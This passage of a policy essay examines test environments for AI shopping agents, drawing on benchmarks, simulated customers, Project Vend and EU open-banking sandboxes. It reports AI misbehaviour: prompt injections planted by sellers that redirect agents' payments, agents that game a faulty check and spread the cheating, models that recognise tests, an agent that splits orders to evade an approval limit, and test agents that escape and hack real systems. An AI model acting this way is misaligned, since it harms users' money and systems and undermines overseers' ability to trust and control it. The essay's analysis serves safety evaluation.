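The software around a model can affect a test result even more than the grader does. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 26.9% of the WebHarbor test tasks with one set of browser-control software and 79.7% with another. A test result therefore applies to a complete agent, and it may no longer be useful if a developer keeps the model but changes the software that connects it to the browser.

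*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on live sites. Its software lets an agent search, fill in forms and go through checkout, then blocks the final request that would place the order. The researchers tried eight models on 153 tasks across 144 sites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and 68 tasks were not completed by any model.

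Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages. Some agents got stuck at bot checks, and many reached the final confirmation but stopped there. Stopping there could be a reasonable failure in a shopping agent, since it can ask the office whether to go ahead.

This method gives developers a real marketplace to practise on, and the marketplace doesn't have to build anything. But it can't test what happens after the order. The marketplace never receives the order, so it can't lose a confirmation, ship a broken printer or refuse a refund. To test those events, somebody has to imitate the marketplace's internal systems.

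### Simulated customers

Some agents deal mainly with people, such as one that answers an office's complaint about a broken printer. Developers usually test these agents by having another AI model play the customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people. Both received the same instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and dealt with the same customer-service agent. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

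The simulated customers gave all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure of what they wanted, and changed course without complaining when the agent made a mistake. They were easier to serve, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers both overestimated and underestimated an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 shopping tasks, spread evenly from ones that an agent running on GPT-4o had never completed with a simulated customer to ones that it had always completed, so its average success rate in simulation was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, so the simulated average looks like a fairly good forecast.

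The forecasts for individual tasks were much worse. With real people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Chance may explain some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because each simulated rate came from only five attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five about a third of the time.

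The agent also served some people worse than others, succeeding 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have had a less accurate picture of service to the second group, because its forecasts were off by an average of 20.3 points for that group and 11.7 for the first.

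On a larger set of tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with one model playing the customer and 75.9% with another. Whoever supplies the simulated customer can therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine points without improving the agent.

### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has tested agents in a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench and in real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the two companies had Claude run small shops in Anthropic's offices. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first shop for about a month and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

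For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and told them to check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. By December 2025, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. But employees could still fool the agents. One proposed fixing the price of January's onions in advance, and the agents were ready to agree until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Claude also offered someone who reported shoplifting a security job, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay, $10 an hour, was below California's minimum wage.

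A simulated shop can include a customer who proposes an illegal onion contract only if its designers think of one. Anthropic says that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". Its account of the second phase of Project Vend, in which its models ran real shops, shows what a simulation can leave out. But the account doesn't compare the shops' profits with the same models' simulated results, so readers can't use it to work out how far off the simulated scores are.

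Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI manager, partly to stop it from handing out discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anyone who tested only for discounts would have judged the manager a success.

The real shops also helped to improve the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on lessons from real use and adds dishonest suppliers to its simulated year of trading. This is a good way to improve a test, but some faults must affect real customers before the test includes them.

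### Forecasts checked after release

The study closest to the ideal comparison, which is missing from finance, covers chatbots and coding agents. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new replies show any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using tools. After release, it makes the same count in the new model's real conversations.

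The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release and made the others in retrospect. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger.

For behaviours whose rates changed substantially, these forecasts were much better than forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Before release, the method would also have revealed a new fault in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

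As with replay in trading, nobody in the recording can respond to what the new model does. That matters more for an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. To simulate coding agents, OpenAI used records of 120,000 tasks that agents had worked on for its employees, and had another model imitate the tools. At first, a program could easily tell the simulated records from real ones. Once the model imitating the tools had the original files and a database of past tool responses, the program did little better than guessing.

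OpenAI could do this because it had the records. When it used a public collection of conversations instead of its own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This supports the view that realistic tests need data that outsiders lack. But here the developer holds that data, so requiring platforms to provide test environments would give testers only part of what they need.

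### Faults that need other agents

Some faults depend on who else is in the market. The preference for the first offer in Microsoft's simulated marketplace would not have shown up in a test with one seller. Bansal and colleagues also found that the agents made worse decisions when they had more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. So the printer agent could do well in a sandbox with three sellers but badly on a marketplace with 100.

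In other runs, some businesses cheated by claiming false awards, inventing customer reviews or putting text in their descriptions that posed as instructions to the buyer's agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while prompt injection often redirected all the payments made by weaker models. These models date from 2025, and the experiment had no live market for comparison, but it shows that an agent's performance depends on how many sellers it meets and how honest they are. Similarly, the AI sellers in *BazaarBench* could promise one item to several buyers only because the simulation had several buyers.

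Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty automatic check, which correct code would fail. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty check, which their instructions forbade.

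When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would not have discovered this effect.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Agents can learn a method that passes the check even from a rejected cheat. Warnings worked better, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent's warning and to 2 after a second.

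Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last.

Results differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible checks would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A test environment whose instructions differ by one sentence from those in live use could give a very misleading result.

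All these tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Shopping agents from different developers don't normally read one another's work. But a company might run several purchasing agents that share notes, and one might record that it got around the approval limit by splitting an order in two. Vaid recommends that tests of leading models let agents see other agents' graded work.

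### Agents that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. But an agent that passes a test may be safe, or it may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. More tests of the same kind can't show which is true, because either agent would pass them all.

OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label records as either real use or a test. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations from OpenAI's simulation as tests, so it apparently couldn't tell the two apart. But it correctly identified traditional tests, which consist mostly of invented examples, almost 100% of the time.

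A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. OpenAI therefore also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests or oversight, and again found similar rates in real and simulated conversations and much higher rates in traditional tests. This check works only as long as models write down what they are thinking, and OpenAI warns that future models may not.

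A typical sandbox for shopping agents is probably more like a traditional test than like OpenAI's simulation. Its products are invented, its test card numbers are published, and it has no other customers. A marketplace could make its sandbox much less obviously a test by using anonymised records of real orders, which is another reason the marketplace's own data would be valuable.

AI models can also mistake real use for a test. GPT-5.2 did so in about one in 19 real conversations. A shopping agent that made this mistake might treat a real purchase as practice and take less care with the money.

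### Training to the test

Developers can make a test uninformative without meaning to. Suppose a marketplace's public sandbox includes one dishonest seller who never ships anything. A developer runs the printer agent, sees it lose money, adjusts it and tries again until it avoids that seller. The agent now passes the test whether it learned to check how long a seller has been trading, which would also help on the live marketplace, or just to avoid that seller's name.

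The WebHarbor team's results include an example of progress on some tests but not on others. Other researchers had trained a small agent, OpenWebRL-4B, by trial and error on live websites. The table compares it with the version before that training and with WebHarbor-4B, which started from the same version but trained on the replicas.

| Test | Before this training | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
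|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena (imitation sites) | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebHarbor (replicas, scripted checks) | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

After training on live sites, the agent did much better on the two tests on live sites but worse on both sets of imitation sites, which include more tasks that require logging in and changing something. The live-site tests alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of its overall ability. A safety score could mislead in the same way if developers trained on the scenarios it covers.

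The agent trained on replicas improved on all four tests, though barely on WebHarbor's own. This is good evidence that training on replicas can help on real websites. The team kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of the training, so the agent couldn't have memorised their replicas. But the result comes from one small model, and the team had an interest in showing that its replicas work.

The same precaution would work for a marketplace, which could publish some scenarios for practice and keep others, with different sellers, products and tricks, for the real test. It would also need to replace scenarios from time to time, because models may absorb published ones in training. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, partly because it came out before the tasks they used.

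### What 3,000 clean runs show

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare fault. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of p per purchase, and each test run is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

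For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a clean record that long would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million live purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

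The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the developer then fixes the fault, they have to restart the count, because the fix may have introduced a new one.

Tests with many runs can be expensive. In *ClawBench*, a task cost an average of $7.51 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.64 with GLM-5, the cheapest model that completed at least a fifth of the tasks. At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost about $22,500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $1,900 with GLM-5, and 300,000 runs would cost about $2.3 million or $190,000. Sandboxes can also be slow. Amazon's sandbox for sellers' software accepts five requests a second. At that rate, if a purchase takes 20 requests, 3,000 purchases would take over three hours and 300,000 would take about two weeks.

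The runs must also be independent. If a developer repeats 30 shopping tasks 100 times each, the 3,000 runs are strong evidence of how the agent does on those 30 tasks, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on the others that customers bring. If the agent either always fails at a task or never does, the developer has effectively tested 30 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

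Evaluation awareness can weaken the result just as much. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of its test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 of the 3,000 runs show how it behaves when it thinks a purchase is real, so the upper bound is again about 10%.

### Which faults a test environment finds

Test environments are best at finding faults that the tester can provoke. Suppose confirmations go missing in one of every 1,000 purchases on the live marketplace, and the printer agent orders again half the time when this happens, so it buys twice in one of every 2,000 purchases. A developer would need about 6,000 runs imitating ordinary trade for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but only five runs for a 97% chance if the test withheld the confirmation every time. To predict how often the agent would buy twice in live use, the developer would still have to ask the marketplace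 how often confirmations go missing.

Tests also reliably find common mistakes in tasks that have a clear right answer. In Xue and colleagues' study, more than half of the failures by Operator, the best agent, came from filtering or sorting incorrectly or not at all, such as ignoring a price range. A sandbox with a few hundred products would soon expose a printer agent that ignores the $300 limit. It would also quickly reveal a preference for the first offer if it had several sellers who replied at different speeds.

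Faults that appear only when someone thinks of a new trick are much harder to find. After months of trying to trick the shopkeeper, Anthropic's employees were losing interest, so the company invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try. The reporters found new ways to get things for free. Anyone can sell on a large marketplace, and a dishonest seller with money at stake will probably try harder than a tester.

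A test environment is also likely to miss very rare faults that nobody knows how to provoke. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would occur about 100 times in a service with a billion conversations.

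A test environment can't reliably expose an agent that behaves well only because it recognises the test. A more realistic environment is harder to recognise, but the developer can't be sure that the agent has missed every clue. Comparing the agent's test records with its first live purchases, as OpenAI does after each release, would help because a sudden change in behaviour would suggest that the agent could tell the test from live use.

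## Whether a legal duty produces usable test environments

A sandbox can reveal that an agent buys something twice only if the sandbox works and the developer can access it. European banks offer the best evidence on whether a law can produce such sandboxes, because EU payment law required them to provide test facilities by the same day in 2019. Many of these banks had little to gain from the firms that would use the facilities.

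### Three deadlines for banks

By 14 March 2019, banks had to publish the documentation for their new access interfaces and open a test facility. By 14 June, they needed a working live interface to qualify for a valuable exemption. From 14 September, licensed outside firms had to use the new interfaces to read account data or start payments.

If a bank's new interface was poor or missing, outside firms could keep reaching accounts as they already did, through the pages where customers log in. The exemption let a bank drop this fallback if it persuaded its regulator that outside firms were widely using the new interface and were satisfied with its design.

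Tink, a company that connects other firms' apps to bank accounts, found that 41% of 442 banks in 10 countries missed the March deadline, according to FF News' *41% of European banks missed latest psd2 deadline*. By mid-June, Tink had located a sandbox for 97% of major European banks. The duty evidently led banks to build sandboxes, though many were late.

The required test environments were often of little use. Tink's *The sobering September preview* (2019) describes tests of more than 100 bank environments in 12 countries against six criteria, including documentation, test data and a realistic login. None met all six. Tink said 14% of the banks had blocked it from testing properly and only 35% of the sandboxes had good enough documentation. Only 65% of the banks had an interface that could fetch account information, or 37% when British banks were excluded.

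Those last two figures show how much British banks raised the average. Suppose a share u of the banks was British and every British interface worked:

u + 0.37 × (1 − u) = 0.65

u ≈ 0.44

If both percentages describe the same set of banks, at least 44% of those banks were British. A developer who needed a bank elsewhere in Europe was much less likely to find a working interface than the overall figure suggests.

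Registration was the first obstacle. Some banks never responded to the online forms Tink submitted, and others took weeks to tell it that they were still processing the request. Some wanted notarised copies of its licences before they would show it dummy data. A few turned Tink away because it was foreign and hadn't bought its digital certificate from a local supplier. Tink suspected that some banks were using registration to limit testing because their interfaces weren't ready.

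Once inside, Tink often found no test accounts or data. Some banks gave each firm a single test customer, so every request returned the same records. Many faked most or all of the login steps, so a developer could finish testing without seeing the login that real customers would face.

Tink thought that moving from the sandbox to production should require only a slightly different parameter in each request. After the June deadline, it tried to connect to 84 interfaces covering about 2,500 banks. None met the regulatory requirements, according to Tink's *Could the poor readiness of APIs put the success of PSD2 in* (2019). Tink reported that 31% of major banks' live interfaces were unavailable, and that every available one caused several problems that the bank's staff had to fix. Tink worked through these problems with the banks in long email threads, conference calls and WhatsApp messages.

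Each interface covered about 30 banks on average, presumably because many banks shared a supplier. A duty on thousands of platforms may therefore require far fewer test environments, but a faulty one can cause problems at dozens of platforms at once.

### What officials found

Tink had an interest in the outcome because it depended on these interfaces and was asking for a longer transition and for banks to keep the fallback. It also chose the six criteria, and its count of zero doesn't distinguish a sandbox that narrowly missed one of them from one that barely worked. Tink did acknowledge that a few sandboxes came close and that banks responded to its feedback.

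Other evidence supports the general complaint. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that issues guidelines on payment law, had set up a working group on the new interfaces. Several participants were worried about the test platforms' reliability, coverage of different situations, and speed of testing for outside firms. The EBA (2019) published its answers three days before the March deadline. Tink may have been one of the participants, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

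The EBA's answers also showed that the rules on performance and availability applied to the live interface but not to the test facility. Banks had to provide a test facility, but no rule specified how many hours a week it had to work. The EBA advised banks that it might be in their own interest to make the tests as close as possible to production.

The live interfaces seem to have improved over the next few years, but not enough. In June 2022 the EBA (2022) made more than 200 proposals for revising the payment rules. One aim was to fix shortcomings in how regulators enforced the removal of obstacles to outside firms, according to its press release, reposted by nocash.ro.

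A year later, the European Commission's *Review of Directive 2015/2366/EU on payment services in the internal market* (2023) found that many outside firms still often used the fallback of going in through the customer's login page, because "certain" banks' interfaces were of poor quality. This finding is milder than Tink's in 2019 that no interface met the requirements, but it came four years after the September deadline.

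Neither review measured the test facilities separately. The Commission noted that the EU had no official statistics on open banking, the sharing of account data with outside firms. In January 2025 the EU's auditors concluded that the impact of EU digital payments policy as a whole remained largely unknown because the Commission had no effective monitoring system and lacked access to the relevant data, according to Finextra's *European Court of Auditors flags concerns over EU price interventions*.

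The duty was also expensive. A contractor for the Commission estimated the one-off cost of implementing open banking at more than €2 billion, although test facilities account for an unknown part of that. Even so, the banks' experience is probably a better guide to the cost for marketplaces than the CFTC's expectations for Regulation AT, because the CFTC assumed that exchanges already had test environments.

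### Fees, opening hours and missing versions

Exchanges have done better than banks, judging by the mostly favourable answers ESMA received in 2021. But firms wanted more realism and easier access.

Several respondents said that test environments weren't available often enough, which delayed the release of new algorithms. They also suggested longer test periods before major changes. But EU rules let an exchange limit conformance testing to scheduled times outside market hours. An exchange that offered testing only on alternate Saturdays might comply, even though a firm that found a bug on the Monday after a session would wait almost two weeks to test the fix.

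The request for a second environment running the exchange's next release reflects a similar problem. A firm that tests only on the current version may not find out how its algorithm performs on the new one until live trading. Respondents also complained about fees and differing procedures, which make testing even harder.

Some respondents wanted a formal way for members to tell exchanges what they needed from test environments, with regulators seeing the answers. ESMA thought some of the more common complaints, including complaints about opening hours and new releases, might justify changes to the detailed rules. It left any changes to a later review and further consultation.

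### What the platform stands to gain

Money probably explains much of the difference between exchanges and banks. An exchange earns fees from the firms that test, while a bank had to open its accounts to firms that might take its customers, and it couldn't charge them for the data. The European Court of Auditors warned that sharing account data free of charge may discourage banks from providing a high-quality service.

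Charging for tests would be a poor solution, given what trading firms told ESMA. A law could instead keep testing free and let platforms charge a regulated fee for live use. Platforms would then earn more when outside agents worked well, so they would have a reason to help developers find faults before live use.

Amazon treats sellers' agents differently from shoppers' agents. In September 2026, it announced a plugin that lets independent sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude (Bishop, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*, 2026). The same week, MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

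Amazon already runs sandboxes for sellers' software, so it could build a good one for rival shopping agents, but it has little reason to. Sellers' agents bring Amazon more products to sell, while shoppers' agents may send customers to another shop and have no use for advertisements.

Competition may change that. Sunil (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, reports that Walmart now allows shopping agents, with purchase approvals and privacy safeguards. If enough people wanted to shop this way, Amazon would lose sales by blocking agents.

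### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court to keep a shopping agent out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent that can shop for the user. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its agent, Comet, was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon's permission mattered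 even when the customer had given theirs.

Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court put the order on hold. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wanted to stifle competition so that it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025.

On 4 August 2026, three appeals judges threw out the injunction. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, said that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and California hacking laws. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects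 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

The case has gone back to the lower court. The ruling is narrow and doesn't require Amazon to admit any agent. Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws. Amazon later blocked Muse using its own restrictions, without needing an injunction.

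The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had submitted statements that the agent "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". It also pointed to security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since addressed them.

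A shared test environment could have settled some of the dispute over Amazon and Comet. If Amazon had let Comet place 1,000 orders in a realistic copy of its shop, both sides could have counted how often the agent missed a better price. An independent expert could have reproduced any security failure.

### When the test keeps agents out

A required test could also give a platform a new way to exclude its competitors. The Perplexity dispute centred on a short text that a browser can send to identify itself. Amazon wanted the text to show when Perplexity's agent was active, which would have let Amazon block the agent. A marketplace that admits only tested agents needs a similar label to tell which agents have passed. If the law required the test but gave agents no right of access afterwards, developers would have to identify their agents, and Amazon could then block them all.

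Even if the law guarantees access to a test environment, whoever runs the test can make it hard to pass. Suppose a marketplace requires 200 test purchases without a mistake. An agent that makes a mistake once in every 100 purchases would pass only about 13% of the time, since 0.99^200 is about 0.13. The marketplace could defend this standard as consumer protection, even if its own agent made as many mistakes and never had to take the test.

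Vague standards are even harder to challenge. In November 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company might still admit outside shopping agents if they gave customers a good experience, according to IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Amazon alone decides what counts as a good experience, it could fail an agent for skipping Amazon's advertisements and recommendations, even if that is what the user wanted.

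Delaying a test can hold back a rival as effectively as refusing one. Suppose the developer of the printer agent fixes the double-order bug, but the marketplace takes three weeks to retest the new version. For those three weeks, customers would have either no agent or one that still had the bug. If the marketplace could update its own agent the same afternoon, the test would favour that agent and make the rival's less safe.

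### Ways to enforce quality

The simplest remedy is to make platforms publish how their interfaces work. EU law required banks to do this by the March deadline, but three months later Tink found adequate documentation for only about a third of the sandboxes. Tink's results were much better in the United Kingdom, which had a common standard. That standard may have helped more than the publication requirement, although British banks may have had other advantages.

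The rest of the EU had two main standards. In 2022 the EBA called for a single one, according to PYMNTS's *EBA Recommends a Standard API for Open Banking in New PSD3*. In its review the following year, the Commission ruled out options for open banking that involved significant new costs or uncertain results, given what banks had already spent. Marketplaces have fewer agent interfaces to rebuild, so agreeing on a standard now would be cheaper than doing so after each has built its own.

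In the EU, a bank that wanted the exemption had to tell its regulator how many outside firms had used its test facility and what they thought of it. The regulator also had to consider how the bank had dealt with the problems those firms raised. This gave banks a reason to address the problems, but a count of users leaves out firms that never got past registration. Those firms could complain to the regulator, which was allowed to take their complaints into account. A log of every application, with the date the bank let the firm in, would have more reliably shown the delays Tink described.

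The threat of losing the exemption was the strongest pressure on quality. The EBA said that a badly functioning test facility would affect a bank's application for the exemption. In *EBA says banks need to increase the quality of their PDS2 APIs*, Tink thought that few interfaces, if any, would qualify if regulators applied the guidelines strictly. An alliance of fintech firms, quoted by FF News, argued that the fallback gave banks a reason to build good interfaces or stop obstructing outside firms. The alliance's members benefited from the fallback, but the reasoning is plausible.

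The results were mixed. Outside firms were still using the fallback in 2023, which suggests that many banks had gone years without the exemption and hadn't improved their interfaces enough to make the fallback unnecessary. Keeping it probably cost banks little, because they needed login pages for their customers anyway. The fallback did protect the outside firms, which could keep serving customers when a bank's interface was bad.

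A similar rule for marketplaces would let agents shop through the ordinary website, as Comet does, whenever the platform's agent interface or sandbox fell below a set standard. Amazon would dislike that, so it would have a reason to build a good interface. But the agents would then be acting on the live site with less testing, so the rule would need to require spending limits or user approvals until the sandbox was fixed.

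Regulators have rarely required equal terms for everyone who uses a test environment. In *Identification and access for testing purposes*, the EBA told the Dutch central bank that banks may also admit firms that neither hold nor have applied for a licence, such as companies that supply software to licensed firms. But banks can give these firms worse service or block them over security concerns, and don't have to mention them in reports to their regulator. A company that builds AI agents for others to run could easily fall into this group.

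For marketplaces, equal terms would have to cover the platform's own agent, which would take the same test, wait in the same queue and meet the same pass mark as its rivals. A regulator could publish both sets of results. If Amazon's agent passed 95% of the time and its rivals' agents 20%, the regulator could run all of them in an independent replica to check whether the rivals' agents were really that much worse. A slow or faulty sandbox would also hold back Amazon's own agent, though equal terms wouldn't make the sandbox realistic.

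The EU's next payment law puts more weight on enforcement. Banks will have to maintain a dedicated interface, with some exceptions, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Binar's summary lists obstacles the law will forbid, such as making outside firms register extra information or customers prove their identity more often than necessary. The Commission insisted in 2023 that giving up the permanent fallback would require much better interfaces and "a robust enforcement regime". Because the law doesn't yet apply, nobody knows whether a list of forbidden obstacles works better than the threat of losing an exemption.

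## What risks test environments themselves create

A law that produced realistic test environments would also create new dangers, because the closer a copy is to the real marketplace, the more harm it can do if something leaks out or unauthorized people get in.

### Test prices on real screens

On 3 July 2017, Nasdaq sent out test data, as it did every day, and some data providers showed it as real prices. That evening, Amazon's shares appeared to have fallen by 87% and Microsoft's to have risen by 79%, according to DW's *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%* (2017). Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) names Google and Bloomberg's own parent company among the providers.

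The test price was apparently $123.456, according to Computerworld's *US tech stock prices go haywire thanks to test data glitch*. Several companies' shares appeared at about that price, so expensive shares seemed to crash and cheaper ones to soar. Amazon seemed to fall 87%, which implies a real price of about $950, and Microsoft seemed to rise 79%, which implies a real price of about $69.

*Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies' Stock Prices Crashing* (Corvo, 2017) reported that nobody traded at the false prices and that Nasdaq's own website was unaffected. The timing helped, because the US stock market had closed at 1 p.m. ahead of a public holiday. If the false prices had appeared at noon, a trading program that took its prices from one of those providers might have mistaken them for a real crash and sold Amazon shares.

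Nasdaq said that third parties had improperly passed the data on. That may be fair, but the data must also have identified real companies, or nobody could have mistaken the test price for Amazon's. FIA EPTA asked for real trading symbols in exchanges' test environments because they make tests more realistic, but real symbols also make a leak worse. If a marketplace's sandbox lists a real printer at $1 and a price-comparison site picks it up, shoppers will try to buy it, which few would do if the product had an obviously fake name.

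The European Commission's regulation for exchanges requires test environments to be effectively separate from production, both for conformance tests and for tests meant to prevent disorderly trading. Its recitals mention testing outside trading hours as an alternative, but its articles require separation even then. Nasdaq's case supports this requirement, because the false prices appeared more than five hours after trading had ended. Online marketplaces never close, so they have no after-hours period for testing.

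The recitals also call for an "adequate fair usage policy" to protect orderly trading, but do not specify what it should contain. Presumably it should stop one member's tests from overloading systems that others need, as Amazon's limit on sandbox requests does. But a strict limit would rule out heavy testing of the kind that might have exposed Nasdaq's fault before Facebook's listing. A sensible policy would let developers book heavy tests in advance.

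### Agents that got out of their tests

An AI agent can escape a test environment without anyone releasing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment with limited internet access. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the agents escaped onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in pursuit of the test's goal. Davis Wright Tremaine, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, says about 700 agents carried out the attack.

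Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

These were tests of hacking, so a shopping test is much less likely to end the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour that is closer to what a shopping agent might do, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but a form that an agent submits by mistake could just as easily be an order. *ClawBench* tests agents on live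 shops and depends on its software to block the final request every time, because any request it missed would place a real order.

All these failures happened while AI companies were testing or using their own models, so they don't support leaving testing to developers. They may increase the need for imitation websites, because a developer who can't let an agent practise on live shops has to find a copy of one. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. OpenAI has said it will stop giving its most advanced models internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

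If the marketplace hosts that copy on the same network as the real shop, an agent that escapes is already close to customers' accounts. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly asks how far compulsory access under the AI AGENT Act would give attackers more ways into a platform. A copy that developers download and run offline, like Google's demo flower shop, avoids this problem. But a marketplace would object to handing over software that contains its trade secrets.

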